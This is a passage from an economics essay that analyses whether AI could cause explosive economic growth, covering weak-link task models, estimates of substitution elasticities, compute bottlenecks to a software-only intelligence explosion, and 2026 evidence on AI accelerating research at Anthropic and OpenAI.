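|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 1 no task is essential, and perfecting even one would make output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, at which unlimited thinking adds 19%. In a more pessimistic calculation, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones finds that GDP would rise by only 19% even if AI replaced cognitive labour making up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result for σ = 0.2.

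The formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so in these figures the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces contribute nothing afterwards. If they all moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the amount of physical labour would double in an economy where thinking, physical labour and capital each earn a third of income. Output would then rise by 100% rather than 50% at σ = 0.5, and by 48% rather than 19% at σ = 0.3. Many of them would need years of training, and some would never do the work well, so the actual gain probably lies between the two figures in each case.

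The formula also gives a one-time gain, not a growth rate. A 50% gain adds about 4 percentage points a year to growth if it arrives over ten years and about 8 if it arrives over five, while a doubling over five years adds about 15. Weak links therefore rule out endless acceleration from thinking alone but allow a few years of very fast growth if AI spreads quickly.

For example, in the extreme scenario from Korinek, Jones and their colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, so many of those AI has replaced have yet to find other work.

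### Automation in the United States since 1950

To estimate how fast weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti measure past automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so all of the gain comes afterwards, as machines keep improving while people improve slowly. For example, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than one was in 1950.

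The main data cover the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. Official statistics provide output, capital, labour and income shares, but nobody publishes the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each decade. They assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs first.

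By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in productivity (output relative to capital and labour combined) up to 2023. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of the work, and the other two thirds would have held back output.

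The ChatGPT estimates are the least reliable part. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called them the key "weak link" in the results and warned that the numbers would probably change. In a test in the March draft, halving the estimated rate of automation reduces the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and of people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. If the true rate was that low, there would be little support for the conclusion that most growth came from automation.

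### Simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate future growth. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They consider three possibilities for the last tasks:

| Long-run case | What happens to growth | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| People always do some tasks (3% in the simulation) | Falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve | Falls to zero |
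| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Depends on how strongly automation speeds up research | Stays between a third and 40% |
| Machines eventually do every task | Explodes, as in an AK model with improving machines | Rises to 100% |

In the first case, machines do 97% of tasks without limit, but the economy nearly stagnates. All income goes to the people doing the remaining 3%, and output grows only as fast as they get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume a rate of 0.5%, which they say they chose by introspection.

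If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the three cases give almost the same growth for the next 75 years. In the January draft, output is 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March draft lowers the 2060 figure to 13%, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in that draft. At least in this version, whether machines can ever do the last 3% of tasks therefore makes almost no difference to a forecast for this century, and how fast they take over the other tasks matters much more.

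In a second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where they outpace people by 9.5 percentage points a year rather than 3.6. In the March draft, growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

Growth in that version starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual US rate, so the simulated economy is already unlike the real one. More importantly, that version assumes that trucks, furnaces and buildings improve as quickly as chips. Both versions also hold the price of capital constant, as the AK model does. The weak links that Jones and Tonetti study are all human tasks, and their results would be lower if hardware also became scarce.

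A measure of feedback, which they call Φ, helps to explain why the two versions differ so much. Growth eventually settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. An approximation from the data is

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / yearly growth of output

For the private business sector, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. For computers, with an automation rate of 4%, it is about 2. The historical economy is almost exactly on the boundary. If σ alone changed from 0.3 to 0.5, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. This would make little difference to the next few decades, because growth near the boundary accelerates very slowly. But the distant part of these simulations deserves little confidence, because such a small change in σ determines whether growth explodes.

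### The case against double-digit growth within 15 years

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and even that an explosion in AI capabilities is under way. Their objection concerns the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth in that time requires five conditions, all of which must hold:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
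- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research and development, so that technology improves explosively.

The condition on spending is Baumol's cost disease applied to forecasts. If the output of automated goods grows by 30% a year and that of everything else by 2%, automated goods must make up 29% of spending for total growth to reach 10%, and 46% for it to reach 15%. In the earlier example, thinking's share of spending fell from a third to 13% in five years. For growth to stay high, AI would have to keep automating new goods as quickly as people shifted their spending away from the old ones.

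Moll and Imas list several places where the money could go instead. Some jobs, perhaps including radiology, are too messy to automate completely. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their work includes much more than reading scans, and cheaper scan-reading makes the rest of that work more valuable.

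Scarce physical inputs would attract spending for the same reason. If AI made designing houses free, buyers would have more money left to bid for building land, and land would make up more of the price of a house. The rise in memory-chip prices during 2026 is a small example, except that people can build more chip factories.

People may also prefer to get some things from other people. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicts that spending will move towards a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value is inseparable from the person who provides them. He compares this with the earlier movement of 40% of American workers from farms to factories and offices. A concert or a therapist's attention might keep its value even if a machine could produce something that looked and sounded the same.

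Demand for human company would hold down GDP growth without necessarily slowing growth in the number of machines. People could spend most of their income on live music and personal care while the number of robot factories doubled every few years. Total consumption would then grow slowly even though the physical economy was growing very fast. Live music is an example of what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which does not have to expand for growth to continue.

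What the owners of machines do with their profits also matters. An economy that reinvests most of its output spends that money on machines and factories, whatever people like to consume. But private investors usually reinvest because they expect customers later, so Moll and Imas's condition about buyers applies. Leam (2026), in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, complains that most economic studies of AI cover only how much more it can help to produce, and rarely what the extra output will be for. New technologies cause growth when they satisfy needs and wants. The spread of broadband internet added only about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s.

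The five conditions for fast growth are closely related, so all five are more likely to hold than if they were independent. If they were independent and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five would be 17%. But AI that could do most jobs throughout the economy could probably also do most research, and research that made robots cheaper would speed up automation elsewhere. The condition about research is also not strictly necessary. As the calculations of robot costs showed, an economy with cheap enough machine workers can grow by 30% a year without further improvement in technology.

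Moll and Imas make a stronger case about timing. Ten or fifteen years is a short time to automate most physical work, build the machines and find uses for the output. Self-driving cars, for example, still make up only a small part of all traffic, more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

### If AI automates the remaining tasks much faster

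*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI executives to how seriously they take weak links. The optimists' best reply is that weak links can disappear quickly. When σ is low, an unautomated task greatly limits output, but σ does not determine how long the task will stay unautomated.

Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how much this matters. When people do fewer tasks, more workers are available for each one that remains, and the output of the weakest links rises. If the capital share stays constant, output per person grows at about 1.43 times the automation rate when σ is 0.3:

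| Share of people's remaining tasks automated per year | Growth per person | Time to automate half the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US average since 1950) | 2.4% | 41 years |
| 7% | 10% | 10 years |
| 21% | 30% | 3.3 years |

So double-digit growth is compatible with strong weak-link effects if AI takes over the remaining tasks about four times as fast as past machines did. Explosive growth requires AI to take over tasks at about twelve times the historical rate for as long as the explosion lasts.

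Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that this will happen. Past machines each did one job, so every new task needed its own invention. AI systems now learn skills that carry over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from that change. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones's faster simulation, in the version used for the talk, reaches only 13% by then.

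The argument is persuasive for cognitive work, where AI has already improved at many tasks together, but weaker for physical work. Bayesian Investor infers progress in physical work mainly from trends in cognitive tests and some promising work on robot dexterity. Skill at installing plumbing may transfer well to wiring a building, but robots still have to reach the building, get inside the walls and avoid damaging them.

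In Korinek and Suh's simulation, growth reaches about 18% a year on the assumption that AI automates all work within 20 years. If it did so at an even pace, AI would take over 5% of the tasks people do today each year. As a share of the tasks that remain, the yearly loss would rise slowly at first and then very fast, from 5% in the first year to 10% after ten years and 50% with two years to go. By contrast, if firms automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, 71% are left after 20 years.

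Fast automation also needs more capital. Aghion and colleagues show that automating another task raises output only if there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each task that people do. Otherwise firms have to take machines away from more useful work. An example with σ = 0.5 and labour fixed at 1 shows how this works. One unit of capital or labour can do one unit of any task that its owner is able to use it for, and all tasks matter equally:

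| Capital | Output if machines can do 80% of tasks | 90% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 18 | 33 | 41 |
| 400 | 24 | 83 | 401 |
| Unlimited | 25 | 100 | Unlimited |

With four units of capital, AI that can do the last fifth of tasks adds nothing to output because there are too few machines to do them, but with 400 units it raises output almost 17-fold. Expecting AI to remove the weak links soon therefore strengthens the case for explosive growth only if the number of machines can also grow quickly.

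Past US data show this effect. Jones and Tonetti find that the productivity of US labour, in the sense used in the Solow model, rose by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023, while that of capital fell by 1.0% a year. Machines improved over this period, but firms spread them over more and more tasks.

Wages would also indicate whether people or machines were scarce. While people do the weak links and machines are plentiful, wages rise with output. Once machines can do everything, a worker can earn no more than the cost of having a machine do the same job. In Farboodi and colleagues' model of explosive growth, wages stagnate in the long run. An economy with 20% growth would still have human weak links if wages were rising rapidly, but probably not if wages were flat.

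Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are not human. That is correct only if investment can increase every other input at the same pace, as in the AK model. The result in the opening example would be the same if "physical work" stood for electricity or robots instead of human labour. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to slow growth after 2030, so σ would still determine how much they slow it.

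### Whether past estimates of σ will still hold

Jones and Tonetti take their value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. The average estimate in one survey of that literature is 0.3, and two recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. When labour is expensive, firms can automate new tasks as well as use more of what existing machines produce. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, so it should be higher than σ.

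AI could change these two elasticities very differently. If machines can do whatever people do, the elasticity between capital and labour becomes very high, because capital is then a near-perfect substitute for labour. But the elasticity between tasks depends on what people want and what physical production requires, and AI does not obviously change either. For example, a car will still need brakes, and extra engines will not make up for missing ones.

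Cheap thinking might make it somewhat easier to replace physical work and materials with thought. Engineers can already use extra calculation to save steel in a bridge or replace some crash tests with simulations. If thinking became almost free, firms would look for many more such substitutions, including some that require redesigning whole products. Past estimates of how readily firms substitute come mostly from modest price changes, so we can learn little from them about what firms would do if thinking became a thousand times cheaper.

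The history of computers is the closest available test, and it supports an elasticity higher than 0.3 if new uses count. The world's computing capacity has grown more than a thousandfold since 2000. If computers had kept doing a fixed set of tasks with σ at 0.3, their share of US income should have fallen almost to zero, but it fell only from 4.3% to 3.0%. Together, these changes imply an elasticity of about 0.95 between computing and everything else. This estimate is rough because it compares world computing capacity with US income, but no plausible correction would bring it near 0.3.

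The difference arises because people put computers into phones, cars and shops as calculation got cheaper, and these new uses made up for most of the fall in price. The static formula leaves out new uses, so its figure of 19% for unlimited thinking is too low as a long-run estimate. Jones and Tonetti's simulations account for them through the rate at which machines take over tasks.

Economists have more reason to trust a low σ between fixed tasks than a forecast that machines will keep taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. The estimate of σ reflects how products fit together, which changes slowly, whereas the automation rate is based on what past machines could do, and AI was built to do the things they could not. According to Bayesian Investor, a later draft by Jones and Tonetti lowers σ to 0.2. Its faster simulation still reaches 13% growth by 2040, higher than in the March draft,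 so a lower σ does not guarantee a forecast of slower growth when the rest of the model also changes.

A rise in computers' share of income would be a useful early sign of faster automation. That share has declined for 25 years because prices fell slightly faster than new uses appeared. Investors in data centres are now betting heavily that it will rise. Their investments will pay off only if customers spend much more on computing than they do now, which would require AI to take over tasks faster than its price falls.

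## Whether AI research can speed up without more computing power

How quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks depends on how quickly AI improves, and AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues trace the idea of AI improving AI to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. The accelerating progress that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. If better algorithms could sustain it on existing chips, hardware would not limit AI research as it limits the rest of the economy, at least for a while.

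### How ideas enter a growth model

Economists call ideas nonrival because many people can use the same idea at the same time, as when two bakers follow the same recipe in separate ovens. Doubling all the machines and workers therefore doubles output without a second set of ideas, and if the ideas improve as well, output more than doubles. This extra return could make growth from research explosive.

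A simple rule for how research produces technology is

growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

where A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the research needed for the next 1% improvement. If β is 0, the next 1% always takes the same effort.

Chips are the best-known example. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling transistor density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over that time, density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, which implies a β of about 0.2. Most other fields they studied had a much higher β.

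As long as people do the research, this rule gives steady growth. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year and β is 1, technology eventually grows by 2% a year. Better technology does not produce more researchers, so the growth rate does not keep rising.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed number of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips do more thinking, so R rises in proportion to A. The rule becomes

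growth rate of A = c × A^(1−β)

If β is below 1, the growth rate rises with the level of technology. The next table starts with A at 1 and growing by 10% a year:

| β | A after 10 years | A after 20 years | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | – | Explodes |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | Infinite | Explodes |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | Stays at 10% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Slows to 3.3% by year 20 |

If β is 0, A doubles in the first five years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. This is a Type II explosion. If β is 2, AI still does all the research, but each improvement makes the next one so much harder that progress slows down.

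Writers on AI usually express the same threshold in terms of r = 1/β, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research increases by 1%. An explosion requires r above 1.

Machines need not do all the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which people remain necessary both in production and in the laboratory. Let output be Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), as before, and let capital enter research with an exponent m:

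growth rate of A = c × K^m / A^β

When technology improves by 1%, saving eventually raises capital by 1/(1 − α)%. That raises research by m/(1 − α)%, which in turn raises technology by m/(β(1 − α))%. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if this last increase is above 1%. With α at one third and β at a half, m only has to exceed one third. Later work corrected an error in the original proof of this example, but the condition follows from this loop.

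However, this loop depends on growth in capital, K. The economy in the example keeps buying more machines for its laboratories, so the example cannot show what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

AI research uses compute in several ways, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats as separate possible bottlenecks. Developers need compute to run the AI researchers, to test ideas in experiments and to train the next model. The calculation above covered only the running of AI researchers. If experiments also need chips, then

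R = F(experiment compute, research labour)

and the outcome depends on σ between the two. The next table holds experiment compute fixed, gives both inputs equal weight and increases the amount of research labour:

| Research labour | Research done, σ = 0 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
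| 1,000 | 1 | 4.5 | 17 | 32 | 270 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5.0 | 510 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, is 0, every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, so a thousand times as many researchers would only wait longer for chips. If σ is 2, they could make up for the experiments they lack the chips to run by thinking harder about the results they have.

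A σ of 0.7 is a fairly severe bottleneck, limiting research to five times its original speed, but it could still allow a temporary burst of progress. Suppose that β is two thirds and that a developer suddenly has unlimited AI researchers. Algorithms improve five times as fast as before at first, then more and more slowly as ideas get harder to find. By the time progress has slowed to its old rate, algorithms are 11 times as efficient as at the start. At the old rate, they would have become only 3.3 times as efficient over the same period.

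In the intermediate case, σ = 1, an explosion may or may not be possible. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a 1% increase in labour raises software progress by only 0.55%. An r of 1.5 for both inputs together therefore becomes 0.83 for labour alone, which is too low for an explosion.

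### Why the only direct estimate gives two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ between compute and labour in frontier AI research. They collected data on research compute, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and they inferred σ from how strongly the companies shifted from researchers to compute in response.

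In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the alternative model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is about zero, so adding researchers could not make up for the shortage.

The models differ in what counts as a unit of compute. The baseline counts calculations, while the alternative also accounts for experiments on the largest AI models becoming far more demanding. The same history can support both results, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that calculations become 10 times cheaper relative to salaries and that companies buy 300 times as many per researcher. The number of calculations per researcher has risen much more than their price has fallen, which implies a σ of about 2.5. But if a useful experiment also needs 300 times as many calculations as before, each researcher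 can run exactly as many experiments as at the start, even though an experiment has become 30 times more expensive relative to a salary. This implies a σ of zero.

The disagreement is about which experiments researchers need, so more data of the same kind would not settle it. The baseline is closer to the truth if researchers can learn most of what they want to know from small models, and the alternative is closer if they can't rely on an idea until it works in a model as large as the best existing ones.

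The baseline estimate of σ, which is inferred from purchases, may also be too high for another reason. AI companies bought more compute partly because investors gave them more money and larger models turned out to work better, and these changes may have raised compute per researcher independently of the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that their measures of research compute and wages are limited, and they plan randomized trials as a better test.

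The alternative model may also be too pessimistic about a software-only explosion. Frontier experiments became more expensive in 2014–2024 largely because companies kept training larger models. If the stock of chips were fixed, the largest models could not keep growing as they did, so the number of full-scale experiments companies could run might stay constant rather than fall. With σ at zero, though, a constant number of experiments would still prevent any acceleration.

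### The argument over a software-only explosion

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. It quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, so it looked at other industries. One study of US manufacturing put σ between labour and capital at 0.7, and Epoch AI argues that a similar value in AI research would be enough to stop a software-only explosion.

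Manufacturing is a weak guide here, because a factory's machines and workers have little in common with experiments and ideas. Applying any constant σ over very large changes is also risky. The compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of around 100 million in the 13 years after 2012. With σ = 0.7 and equal weights, the formula would have implied in 2012 that unlimited chips could speed up AI research only five-fold. That seems much too low, because much of modern AI could not have existed on the computers of 2012. The formula may underestimate the effect of unlimited researchers just as badly, although we have no comparable history of a huge increase in labour with compute fixed.

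Those who expect an explosion can also point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method trains a given model with half the calculations, the same chips can test twice as many models. When algorithms improve experiments and AI researchers equally, both inputs to R grow together and σ no longer matters. The case for a bottleneck is strongest if small experiments are uninformative and the savings have to go into larger experiments instead of more of them.

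There is some evidence that progress in algorithms depends partly on growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help large models much more than small ones. His example is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. To use invented numbers, this design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from using old ideas with more compute, and those gains would not happen if compute were fixed.

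Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. All are above the threshold of 1, but not by a large margin.

Davidson thinks the correction for scale is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from only months or a year before. In another example with invented numbers, a company triples its training compute in a year and finds that its new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. At the old scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient, and using that figure lowers the growth rate of efficiency by 24%. If the published estimates of r contained the same error, they would fall to between 0.9 and 1.4, and the lowest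 would no longer imply an explosion. Holding experiment compute constant as well, with the exponents that Tadepalli uses, would put the whole range below 1.

AI companies could reduce this uncertainty considerably by training models with each year's best algorithms at the previous year's scale and publishing the results, as Davidson recommends. They would have to use some compute to train models they did not otherwise need, and competitors would learn how fast each company was improving.

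### Research tasks that still need people

Research can also be held back by its slowest tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology can raise efficiency, which provides more AI research from the same chips, or capability, which lets AI take over some of the human tasks.

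Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises AI research per chip by η% and reduces the share of human-only tasks by μ%. Efficiency alone cannot cause an explosion, because extra AI researchers cannot help with tasks AI cannot do. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, which also prevents an explosion. In the long run, whichever of the two improves more slowly limits research. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3 and r is 1.5, an explosion requires η above 0.67 and μ above 0.47. The second condition means that AI must take over almost half a percent of the remaining human-only tasks each time technology improves by 1%.

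The model leaves out compute for experiments, so even if AI meets both conditions, a shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration.

### What happened at Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI research had accelerated, though researchers disagreed about why. From August to October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic using internal data and interviews. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

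The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

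Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping if METR is right. Models improve through both larger training runs and better algorithms, so if training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, about four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra thinks the figure might now be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

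Cotra's calculation assumes a value for σ, so it is not evidence for that value. With σ at 2, the same acceleration would take about three to six times as much labour. With σ at 0.7 it would take five to 26 times as much, and with σ at 0.5 even unlimited labour would at most double the rate. If AI multiplied labour by ten with no change in compute, algorithms would improve 3.2 times as fast at σ = 1 and 2.4 times as fast at σ = 0.7. METR's range is too wide to distinguish between these two speeds.

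But compute did change. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for them, and that this added compute accounts for much of the acceleration. In the formula he uses, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, 55% of the combined effect is attributed to labour. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own contribution is below half.

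nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that does not involve AI researchers at all. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply made the same advance later. If AI assistance had caused a separate doubling on top of that, the fastest company should by now be improving four times as fast as the original trend, and none is.

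Data from OpenAI weaken this explanation as a general account of 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it receives any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) points out that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A late start on reinforcement learning could not cause that. But the test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the loss also falls when a company trains a model with more compute, so the data do not show that algorithms improved seven times as fast.

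Anthropic has since provided evidence on how much its progress depends on compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

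Developers can make much better models without much larger training runs, but they may still need more chips. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its maximum speed, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Much of the rest went to serving customers, but some paid for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

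No leading company has tried research with fixed compute, so none of this tests it. If METR is right that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, the evidence from 2026 counts against a σ close to zero. It provides little information about whether progress could keep accelerating after the supply of chips stopped growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also finds the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress.

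### Why hardware research matters so much

Forethought is more confident about feedback that includes hardware. It estimates about a 65% chance that AI could sustain acceleration just by improving chip technology, and about an 80% chance that it could do so just by expanding chip production.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) formally model such feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model economy has several research sectors, including software and hardware, and advances in one sector make research in others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Forethought based its estimates partly on earlier work by two of these economists, so the two sources are not independent.

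A simplified version with only software and hardware shows how the condition works. Suppose that AI does a share f of the tasks in each kind of research, that σ between tasks is 1, and that compute limits only how many AI researchers can run. If the amount of AI labour rises by 1%, research in a sector rises by f%, and its technology eventually improves by r × f%. Better software and better chips both increase the AI labour that a given budget buys, so their effects add up. Growth explodes if

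(r × f for software) + (r × f for hardware) > 1

For software, take an r of 1.2, the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range. For hardware, the history of chips implies an r of about 5. The shares of tasks that AI must do are then:

| Share of software research automated | Share of hardware research needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 75% | 2% |
| All | None |

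Automating a fifth of hardware research has as much effect as automating five sixths of software research, because chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns.

Hardware research also relieves the shortage of experiments. In the earlier case where experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45, software research alone falls short of an explosion even if AI does all of it, because 1.2 × 0.55 is only 0.66. But a 1% improvement in chips allows more experiments and more AI researchers, which eventually raises software efficiency by 3.5%. Chips and software together then provide 4.5% more AI labour. With an r of 5 for hardware, AI needs to do only about 4% of hardware research for an explosion to occur.

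Davidson and colleagues reach a similar figure in a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

The simplified version's result also depends heavily on the past performance of chip research. That performance dates from decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors, and Thompson and colleagues' figures show how much progress in conventional processors has slowed since. If r for hardware were 1 instead of 5, AI would have to do 22% of hardware research rather than 4%. That is still a modest share for a system that can already do all software research, although chip research involves laboratories, test factories and materials as well as calculation.

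A better chip design also has no effect on research until the chips are made and installed. Chip factories take around two years to build, so six years allows only about three rounds of improvement that need new factories. Designs that existing factories can produce would be ready sooner. Software can go through many more rounds in six years, so growth in the final years before the predicted date would depend almost entirely on software. This again raises the question of whether software research needs more computing power for experiments.

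### From faster research to faster growth

Explosive growth in AI software would not by itself produce explosive growth in GDP. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, unlimited software only doubled what the existing hardware produced. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. They expect automated research to bring about this change faster, but doubt that it would necessarily cause it by itself.

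AI research may affect growth most by lowering the price of physical equipment. In the earlier example of machine workers, cutting their price from $200,000 to $20,000 raises growth from about 4% a year to 38%. If AI researchers could design robots and chips that cheap within a few years, the economy would grow explosively even if research then stopped improving. If they only found better algorithms for the same data centres, most of the economy would still lack the machines needed for such growth.

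## Land, energy and other inputs that cannot be multiplied

Even very cheap robots need space, energy and metal. Investment can produce more robots, but it cannot enlarge the Earth or increase the sunlight that reaches it. Economists call such inputs fixed factors and often use "land" as shorthand for all of them.

To add land to the AK model, let K be all the machines, including the robots that have replaced workers, and let W be the amount of land:

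Y = A × K^α × W^(1−α)

Machine owners receive a share α of income and landowners receive 1 − α. The model is the Solow model with land in place of labour, so growth from adding machines eventually stops.

How long that takes depends on land's share. The next table uses the economy from earlier sections that saves 25% of output, loses 5% of its capital a year and starts with output worth two thirds of its capital. Technology does not improve:

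| Land's share of income | Growth at the start | Growth after 50 years | Output when growth stops (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 11.7% | Growth never stops |
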